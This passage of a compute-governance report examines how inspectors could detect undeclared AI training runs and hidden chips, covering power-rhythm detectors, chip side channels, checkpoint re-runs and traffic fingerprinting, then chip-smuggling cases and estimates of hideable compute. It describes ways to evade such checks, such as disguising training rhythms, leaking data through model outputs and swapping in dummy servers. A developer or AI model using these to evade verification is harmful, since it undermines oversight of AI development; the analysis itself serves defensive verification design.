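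Erben and colleagues make much the same division for the EU. To find under-reported runs, they would compare the developer's hardware estimate with one based on the model's design, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. The first two can differ by a factor of two even without cheating. A developer could therefore report a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP as 9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, without creating a suspicious gap. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a violation, but they accept that the comparison cannot reliably expose fraud when the developer supplies the figures.

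One proposal for finding training runs that a developer does not declare at all is to identify large cloud customers and map large clusters. This would narrow the list of suspects but would not reveal a hidden run at a site already on the map. Another is to estimate the computation used to train a model from its test scores, which is possible only if the regulator can test the model.

Checking that a developer has declared all its work depends on checking that the declarations are accurate, because a developer could cover a hidden run by overstating its declared work. Baker and colleagues consider several ways to do this and how inspectors could respond. If a developer claims to have run a job more often than it did, inspectors can look for near-duplicates among the declared jobs. If it declares a model's answers but predicted them with less compute, inspectors can also require the intermediate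 results. The hardest case is code that contains calculations the developer never performed. Inspectors would have to examine the code for steps that serve no purpose.

A developer might also understate one run slightly and leave out a second, small one, so that neither violation is large enough to matter by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

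### Power that rises and falls

Several other checks could shrink the unexplained part of the total, at some cost in confidentiality.

| Check | What it adds | What it could expose | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and chip-hour totals | How much the site ran | Very little | Routine use in billing |
| Power patterns | Whether chips are training | Possibly the model's design | Single real chips and a simulated data centre |
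| Classification by cloud companies | The type and maximum size of a customer's jobs | What each customer is doing | Recorded test workloads |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a job produced the claimed result | The model, data and code | A few training experiments |
| Taps inside the cluster | What the chips send each other | The model and data | Design only |
| Fingerprints of outside traffic | A fixed record of what entered and left | Little, if the device works as designed | A small software simulation |

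Changes in a site's power draw over time can help distinguish training from other work, which its total energy use cannot do. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls with each round. Serving, or running a finished model for users, has no such shared rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power records from a data centre whose operator claimed to use it only for serving. They used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path of a changing quantity through noisy measurements. When the operator didn't try to hide the training and the meter took at least two readings a second, the algorithm detected at least 96% of the training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

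They then tried eight ways to disguise the training. The only one that worked was to vary the work done in each round by an extreme amount. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also meant that a model needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss. A developer would therefore have to hide two to almost four times as much work, which would make the gap in the site's totals easier to notice.

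The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If inspectors tested 100 honest sites once a day each, they would get a false alarm about every ten days, which seems manageable. A more serious limitation is that the test is meant to detect training at sites that declared none. Many large sites openly train models, and the rhythm alone would not prove that one of them was training an extra model.

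Sensors on individual chips could help there. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe clipped to a single Nvidia H200 to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Its classifier separated training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The paper also tested four ways to make training look like serving. For three of the four, the classifier caught at least 99% of the disguised training after being trained only on the other disguises.

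At a site with 100,000 chips, a classifier with 97% accuracy would still produce about 3,000 wrong labels each time inspectors checked. Repeated readings would remove many of those errors, unless the same program fooled the classifier every time. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the more relevant task of comparing a GPU's supply current with what the operator declared. It uses H200 recordings in which researchers hid bursts of training inside declared serving.

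Finer measurements risk exposing more confidential information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites research from 2022 in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network it was running. A developer could reasonably refuse a probe on every chip while accepting a meter on the whole building.

### What a cloud company can tell a regulator

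If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's billing records can confirm some of its claims. But Erben and colleagues point out that rented capacity gives only an upper limit on the size of a run, since the customer may have used part of it for something else. The check is also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as Google Cloud and Google DeepMind do. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments. Alternatively, developers could volunteer their cloud records as proof of compliance.

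Cloud companies could classify jobs more precisely from the performance readings that chips already produce. The dataset for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* includes 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as serving or as non-AI work. The paper compares this approach with WAVE, an earlier method that identified serving with 87% to 93% accuracy but needed detailed counters that increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which no cloud company would accept for every job. However, whoever controls the machine could fake the readings chips already produce or replay old ones, so these readings are better evidence when an independent cloud company collects them than when a developer reports on its own data centre.

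Any classifier also depends on training and serving staying different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two converge. Reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction, because a model can spend much of its training writing answers, as it would when serving customers.

### Re-running the declared work

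The most direct way to test a declared training run is to repeat some of it. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model partway through training. Inspectors could choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, resume training from the first with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the second. They could test declared serving in the same way, by rerunning a random sample of users' requests through the declared model.

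Re-running 1% of the example site's monthly work would take about 1,000 H100s for a month, equal to 1% of the site's chip count. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so re-running that much work could use up the 1% budget by itself.

A match does not fully prove that the declared training happened, because a developer might construct a false record, for example by joining pieces of two real runs. Random checks would probably miss the join, since every other segment is genuine. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. Inspectors could also require a random starting point and a random data order, and check that each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have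 tried these defences in only a few experiments, and a random data order is not possible when a model generates its own training data during training.

To re-run any of a developer's computations, inspectors need its model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a small cluster guarded by both sides. The inspectors would supply and secure the chips, and the developer would control what information leaves the room, so that the inspectors could take out little more than a verdict.

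Reproducing declared jobs mainly tests whether the declarations are accurate. Even if inspectors reproduced every declared job perfectly, they could learn about a job the developer left out only by comparing the sum of the declared work with the site's total.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A hidden training run is of limited use if the finished model cannot leave the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every connection between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the developer to put the matching data into a secure facility, where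 a computer checks it against the declared work. The developer cannot substitute harmless-looking data, because its hash would not match.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side gets a copy of the signal and can check what the other's equipment sent. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry a secret message, such as spare fields in the packet headers and the gaps between packets. Some replacement values must be random, and whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

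The largest remaining gap is that a developer could hide data in the model's answers. Rounding in the chips can make the same model give slightly different answers to the same request, so inspectors who re-run a request have to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance could let a developer hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so smuggling out the same model that way would take millions of years.

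Making the calculations exactly repeatable would fix the first leak, because inspectors would no longer need to tolerate any difference. In April 2026 DeepSeek released software that does this, apparently with little loss of speed. Repeatable calculations would not solve a more basic problem, because the device records traffic at the edge of the cluster and cannot directly prevent a hidden run. A developer could train a model in secret, use it inside the building and send out only short conclusions.

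Taps between the chips would come closer to detecting the training run itself. But a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a 1-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep only samples or analyse the data as it passed. The fastest links, between neighbouring chips, use proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. Baker and colleagues also say that using such data to show that a cluster ran only its declared code is an unsolved problem.

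### Why a long run is easier to catch than a single act

Random checks are far more likely to catch a hidden training run than a single forbidden act. Suppose the example site keeps an hourly record for each server. Its 12,500 servers produce 9 million records in 30 days. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP occupies a tenth of the site, so 900,000 of the records are false. If inspectors check 50 records at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

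If the developer falsifies only one record, perhaps to hide one banned use of an approved model, the same 50 checks have a 1 in 180,000 chance of finding it. Cankaya's broader rules would therefore be much harder to enforce by sampling than a limit on training, unless the developer broke them often.

The number of random checks needed to detect false records depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the size of the site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. At Colossus 2, 0.1% of a month's work is about 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposed treaty limits. Cankaya also notes that a state hiding work while trying to stay in an agreement must avoid detection at every check.

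These calculations rest on two uncertain assumptions: that a false record looks false when somebody checks it, and that each check is an independent chance to catch it. Against the best disguise, Kimpson and colleagues' method caught training in as few as 27% of five-minute observations. If those observations were independent, an hour of them would catch 98% of runs, but a whole day caught as few as 87%. The day-long test used a stricter false-alarm rate, which explains some of the difference, but a disguise that works once will probably tend to work again.

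Honest records can also fail a check, for instance because of a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If that happens to one honest record in 1,000, 50 checks at an honest site will produce at least one failure about 5% of the time. If inspectors waited for two failures before investigating, false alarms would fall to about 0.1%, and they would still catch the 10^25 FLOP run 97% of the time. However, they could not catch a single false record, and a developer could try to pass off real violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed from a failed check to a finding of error or malice.

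### From one chip to a working cluster

None of these newer methods has been tested in conditions close to an inspection of 100,000 chips that belong to a hostile state. The power classifier worked on one chip at a time, and the building-level detector worked on simulated data. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation of their traffic device handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. They have not yet built a demonstration, but they expect a small team of engineers to need only a few months for one, and they point to commercial equipment that already processes traffic at such speeds.

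Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Electricity meters, chip-hour records and cloud companies' billing data, which are available now, could probably reveal undeclared work that used most of a site, but not work that used a tenth of it.

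Employees are the other source of information available now, and they may know what a cluster is running even when no instrument can detect it. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send all relevant staff to an office secured by the inspectors, with visits of equal length so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. But a determined state could confine a secret run to a few loyal engineers and tell everyone else that the chips were doing declared work.

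## Whether counts and inspections survive deception: the record of chip smuggling

American officials have several years' experience of counting chips held by people who lie about them, though no inspector has yet searched a hostile state's data centres for hidden AI work. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US licence to send the most advanced chips to China, where a smuggled chip may fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. An export inspector only has to check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be, which is simpler than what a treaty inspector would have to check. If liars can defeat the simpler check, the more complicated ones deserve less confidence too.

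### Dummy servers in a rented warehouse

The largest case so far concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian firm, named in court papers only as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. Most of the servers then allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes.

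Supermicro's compliance staff came to audit the stock of servers in August 2025, and an officer of the US Department of Commerce came to inspect it later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had thousands of dummy servers ready, which were non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. Before the Commerce visit, Sun and a broker allegedly put serial-number stickers on the dummies and packed them in Supermicro's boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

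An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can't confirm that the servers are real. To check, inspectors can make the machines do something a replica can't. If a fifth of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, switching on 20 chosen at random would expose at least one dummy about 99% of the time. A warehouse may lack the power and cooling for this, so inspectors might have to take the sample to a test bench. They would also have to choose the sample themselves, on the day of the inspection.

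The claim that the servers were in storage was suspicious. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia's newer B200s. At $2 per chip-hour, 80,000 chips could earn up to $3.8 million a day in rent. An honest buyer might keep some in boxes while it finished a building, but it would hurry to install them.

The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first raised suspicion. The clearest signal in the court papers is that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. Yet it had become one of Supermicro's largest customers in 2024, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a Russian trade site's account of the indictment. Anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's leases and electricity contracts could have seen the problem without inspecting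 the servers.

Shipments also surged before a US rule requiring licences for Southeast Asia was due to take effect in mid-May 2025. (The Trump administration later scrapped the rule.) At least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May, at roughly seven times the average weekly rate over the two years. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* reported that when the government announced the rule in January, Liaw allegedly urged an executive at Company-1 to speed up the orders to get them done before 13 May. Honest buyers also hurry before a deadline, so a surge like this is a reason to inspect but little more.

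Supermicro had also conducted an internal investigation in 2024, which reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the export controls (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). According to the dates in the court records, the alleged scheme was already under way. A larger sample might not have helped, because prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1 falsified the documents that named Company-1 as the user. Reviewing paperwork can catch careless forgers, but catching competent ones requires comparing it with a record that the forgers did not write.

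Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express) reports that the indictment also accuses him of making false statements to the Commerce officer during an inspection in December 2025. His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what anyone else knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because a grand jury had demanded documents from the company that might help his defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang is still a fugitive.

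Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies. A second internal investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company gave few details, however, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has also subpoenaed it. The final customer is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes Company-1 as a Thai firm whose servers went on to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving banned hardware.

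### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inventory

In the Megaspeed case, the signal was a gap between the number of chips imported and the number Nvidia counted. Bloomberg's reporters added up customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia and found that the Singaporean cloud company had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference of about 50,000 chips is 37% of the imports and would be worth $1.7 billion at the average import price of about $34,000 per chip.

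The comparison is useful because Megaspeed supplied neither number. Customs offices recorded what arrived, and the manufacturer recorded what it saw. Dummy servers could not have changed the customs figure.

The gap could still have innocent explanations. Some chips could have been in warehouses or on their way to a site, and Megaspeed could have sold others lawfully. Any chips it moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might appear in both countries' customs records. *Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025), a summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that Nvidia said it had inspected the sites several times and accounted for every chip. That is hard to reconcile with an inventory of 86,000 unless the import figure is much too high or Nvidia was checking against a shorter list. An inspector who works from the owner's equipment list can find every item on it without detecting imports missing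 from it.

Bloomberg reported no clear evidence that Megaspeed had moved chips to China illegally, but it did find oddities in the company's finances and ownership. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, about an eight-hundredth of the value of its later imports, and did not explain where the money came from. It had started as a subsidiary of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. In November 2023 a shell company owned by a Singaporean took it over, and four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Start-ups can borrow and companies change hands for ordinary reasons, but together these facts would have given a supplier reason to ask questions before shipping.

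Power offers a rough check on the chip counts. At 1 kilowatt each, 136,000 chips need 136 MW, and more than half of Megaspeed's were Blackwells, which use more than that. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* puts Megaspeed's share of one Malaysian site at 68.4 MW. Megaspeed used other sites too, so this figure alone can't show whether chips were missing. An investigator could add up the power in all its leases, and a total far below 136 MW would mean many of the chips were switched off or somewhere else.

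Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported in April that the landlord of the 68.4 MW site, a company owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, had replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company. Singapore has confirmed that it is examining whether Megaspeed broke local laws. The US Commerce and Justice departments gave details of their own investigation in November 2026, MeriTalk reported. No court has yet decided whether any of the 50,000 chips went to China.

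### Customs, tax and procurement records

Smugglers also leave traces in China, where it is legal to sell chips that the United States restricts and buyers have little reason to hide them from the authorities. The Shanghai companies, for example, pledged restricted servers for loans. Bloomberg found another case in invoice records from China's tax administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The records showed that Sharetronic, a Chinese firm that sells and rents AI servers, had sold a Shenzhen subsidiary about 300 servers for $92 million, or about $300,000 each, which is a normal price for a server with eight restricted chips.

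Trade statistics cover many more companies but give less detail about each one. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade seldom match exactly, because import values usually include freight and insurance and the two customs offices may classify a machine differently. Freight would add only a few per cent, though, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's.

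Goods that pass through a Malaysian port on their way elsewhere could explain much of the rest, since Malaysia might never count them as exports. False declarations could also explain much of it, if exporters declared servers as something else or named Hong Kong as the destination. Malaysia also had less reason than the United States to look closely, since its law did not class servers with AI chips as controlled goods in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

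The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 10,700 servers at Sharetronic's price, or 85,000 chips at eight per server. That is a maximum, because the trade category also covers ordinary servers. It also covers only one route, since servers that went through Thailand, as Company-1's reportedly did, would not appear in Malaysia's figures. The gap is best used to pick individual shipments to check for prices and product codes that don't fit the description on the form.

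Procurement records identify buyers but understate the number of chips. C4ADS traced at least 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutions, too few to affect any estimate of the total. But the records show that public bodies were willing to document such purchases and did not have to pay an extraordinary price.

Evidence can also come from where chips are used, as when B300 chips were identified in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. The B300 is a Blackwell Ultra chip, like those in the rack pledged in Shanghai, so its presence in China needs explaining whatever the paperwork says. But one identification doesn't show how many chips there are or how they got there. To stop the next delivery, the United States would still have to trace the chips through serial numbers and sales records back to the first buyer.

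### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Each of these records covers some of the trade, but none shows how much it missed. Epoch AI (2026) tried to estimate the total by counting smuggled chips once as they left lawful channels and again as they came up for sale in China. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two counts should roughly agree.

The diversion count starts from a list of 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100e.

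| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten others | 27,000 | 30,000 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. The number that reached China is also uncertain in the smaller cases. Hsu, a buyer, arranged to purchase over 7,000 chips from Lenovo, but Epoch counts only the 1,776 believed, based on his plea deal, to have reached China. Epoch then reduces the total to about 80% to allow for mistaken or exaggerated reports, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light.

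A rough calculation starts with three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, which come to about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves about 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, the true total is four times that, or 600,000. Epoch's simulation repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a range. Its median for this side is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

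The resale count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sold, a method from Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found dozens of sellers in 2024. Epoch estimates that there were 38 to 150 sellers that year and that most sold 204 to 12,000 chips annually. Values near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a dealer, so Epoch assumes that dealers handled about 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000.

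Epoch allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20. The *Financial Times* reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, nearly $400 million of them through one dealer, Gate of the Era. The estimate based on resales is about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) over both years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combines the sides by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion because prosecutors have given specific quantities for some of those cases. This produces the published estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

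The lower end of that range looks too high. It is above the lower ends of both ranges that went into it, 180,000 and 230,000. Averaging narrows a range when the errors on the two sides are unrelated, because a draw that is too low on one side is often offset by one that is too high on the other. But these two sides share some evidence. Five cases are in both lists, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* saw on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. Epoch also calls it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e reached China, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion range that begins at 180,000. A figure near 200,000 is probably a better cautious minimum.

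### The detection rate does most of the work

Epoch describes the share of diversion that has come to light as the biggest source of uncertainty on that side. Its main text puts the share at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. Dividing the same 150,000 H100e by these values gives 1.5 million at 10%, about 600,000 at either median, 250,000 at 60%, and 187,500 at 80%.

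| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled | H100e undetected for each one detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 9 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 3 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 0.25 |

The two versions have almost the same median, so the choice between them hardly affects the central estimate, but at the lower end, moving from 60% to 80% removes a quarter of the total. The spread from 190,000 to 1.5 million is close to Epoch's whole range for diversion, so most of that range comes from one number that nobody has measured.

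Epoch's median of about 25% draws on research into other crimes, in which investigators caught roughly 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch argues, it seems rightly, that smuggling should be easier to detect than to stop, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender also learns about the earlier shipments. Chip smuggling may also be unusually concentrated, and a $2.5 billion scheme has many more chances to go wrong than a student with six chips in a suitcase. Suppose 60% of the computing power in very large schemes has come to light, but only 10% of that in smaller ones. The same evidence then gives about 215,000 H100e from large schemes and 240,000 from small ones, or 455,000 in all. These percentages are as much guesses as Epoch's, but they show that a single average rate can hide large differences between schemes.

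A rate of 25% would also mean that, for all the computing power in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases that actually went to China, there is three times as much that no prosecutor or reporter has noticed. Some of it would be in ongoing investigations. Commerce had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the public heard of the case.

Two other estimates are lower but well within Epoch's range. CNAS covered 2024, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for 2025. Epoch added the two to get a total for both years. The years do not add up exactly because the figures are medians.

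| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | Chips, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, then ChinaTalk | 103,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e | 378,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 663,000 H100e | 466,000 |

Epoch's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% higher in H100 equivalents (H100e). The gap is wider in H100e mostly because the two assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed more of them were older H100s. Epoch has the better evidence, since prosecutors describe shipments of B200s, which are Blackwells, and the *Financial Times* found the B200 to be the most widely available chip.

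The three estimates agree on the rest, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, all three estimates share the error. The diversion cases are the only independent check, and an estimate based on them depends on the detection rate.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia maintains that diversion is insignificant, which is fair relative to its own business. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so diversion of 660,000 would be about 5% of its sales, and the upper figure of 1.6 million would be 12%. The servers in the Supermicro case cost $2.5 billion over two years, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $200 billion in 2025 alone.

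For China the same chips are a large share. Its customers had bought about 1.16 million H100e through official channels, so Epoch's median would add more than half as much again, making up roughly a third of the country's total. Even if Nvidia is right that there is little smuggling beyond the known cases, the 150,000 H100e left after Epoch's discounts would equal 13% of what China acquired lawfully. That figure falls below 5% only if Megaspeed diverted nothing and prosecutors have greatly overstated how much of Company-1's stock reached China. This remains possible until the trials are over, but Sun's guilty plea has made it less likely.

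Nvidia is also poorly placed to judge, because it sold the chips, inspected the buyer itself and then reported that nothing was missing. In one case Epoch lists, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The chips apparently reached China anyway, since Epoch leaves out attempts known to have failed. A visit at installation can't show where a server will be six months later. Regular return visits or the remote location checks that Congress has considered could, and someone other than the seller should carry them out.

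### What an AI developer could do that a smuggler could not

Most of the people in these cases were brokers and resellers. They had to find customers, which is how reporters found many of them. A developer that bought undeclared chips for its own use would not need to advertise, and Epoch notes that schemes run entirely inside one company are harder for journalists to learn about. If the developer bought and used the chips in one country, it would not create customs records either, so the comparison that exposed Megaspeed would be impossible. The detection rates for smuggling therefore can't be applied directly to developers, whose rate would be lower on these grounds.

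Other differences between smugglers and developers help the inspector. A smuggler needs to hide a chip only until it is sold, perhaps for a few weeks, while a developer has to house and power it for years, with staff who know what it is used for. Large developers are also few, and they have auditors, lenders and a reputation, whereas a broker who loses a shell company can register another. Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, yet its imports of Nvidia hardware had reached at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. A well-known American developer would struggle to spend a comparable extra sum without questions from its investors.

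The openness of the Chinese chip market is a poor guide to how a state would behave under a treaty. Chinese companies openly issued invoices for chips that Washington had banned, and borrowed against the chips, because Beijing had not banned them. A government that had agreed to limit its own computing power would classify such records. American investigators could then see only what happens outside that country's borders, such as chips leaving a factory or port and never reaching the declared buyer.

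The dummy-server tactic is the one most directly applicable to a chip registry. A state could declare its chips honestly on the first day, then move some to a secret site and leave replicas with the right serial numbers in their place. A yearly count of cabinets would still match the declaration. To detect the swap, inspectors would need to run a calculation on machines they chose themselves and check that the building's electricity use matched the number of chips supposedly working there. Export officers could have done both in 2025 with existing equipment.

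Insiders can undermine both export checks and audits at AI developers. Liaw was a senior vice president and board member of the company whose compliance staff the dummies were allegedly meant to deceive, so the staff may have been working against a colleague who knew how their checks worked. An AI developer's internal auditors could be in the same position. But insiders can sometimes help investigators, since everyone who takes part in a deception can also describe it. Sun's plea is part of an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate. Investigators can also find evidence without a cooperative insider. In Hsu's case, the U.S. Department of Justice traced more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to him and his company, which falsified shipping papers could not conceal.

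## How much compute could stay hidden, and whether it would matter

Estimates of how much computing power a state could hide range from about 10,000 H100e to more than a million. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things: the largest secret site, all the chips that nobody can locate, or the share of the world's stock that one government could divert before an agreement began.

### The estimates and their assumptions

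Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner is actively hiding them, though a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. About a million chips would probably stay unexplained after further tracing, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single hidden cluster of that size is implausible because it would have about as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, which needs almost a gigawatt.

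Hidden compute could also exceed this bound, because a government could order a company to move chips to a secret site after they had been counted as traced.

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that writes scenarios about AI, gives a more detailed estimate in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but gives it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

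Sources give different figures for how much compute China could hide under Plan A. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), says that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for. In the scenario's main text, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The scenario's supplement on covert projects gives a range of 0.1% to 1.4%, so Alexander's figure is close to the supplement's worst case.

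| Estimate | H100e | Share of world stock | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million | 5% of 20.2 million | Chips still unexplained after further tracing |
| Epoch AI | 660,000 | 3% of 20.2 million | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 |
| Plan A's supplement | 1.5 million | 0.75% of 200 million | What China could divert before a deal in 2029 |
| Plan A's cheating branch | 500,000 | 0.25% of 200 million | The covert project in the story |

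The numbers of chips differ only by a factor of three, but the shares of the world's stock differ by a factor of 20, mostly because Plan A forecasts that the stock will grow tenfold by 2029. A hidden cluster with a tiny share could still be large enough for a training run, because the number of chips a run needs doesn't depend on how many everyone else owns. At 40% utilisation and 1 kilowatt per chip, hidden clusters could do the following.

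| Hidden cluster | Power | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 500 MW | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1,500 MW | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |

Plan A's covert project could therefore exceed the highest of the proposed treaty limits, 10^27 FLOP, in two months with 0.25% of the world's chips.

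### How Plan A gets below 1%

Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's chips to a named owner. Plan A expects governments to do much better because companies would have to declare what they own. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a company blog's guide to the scenario, describes the steps. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million, publish their purchases, and chip makers publish their sales. Within a year, the governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100e.

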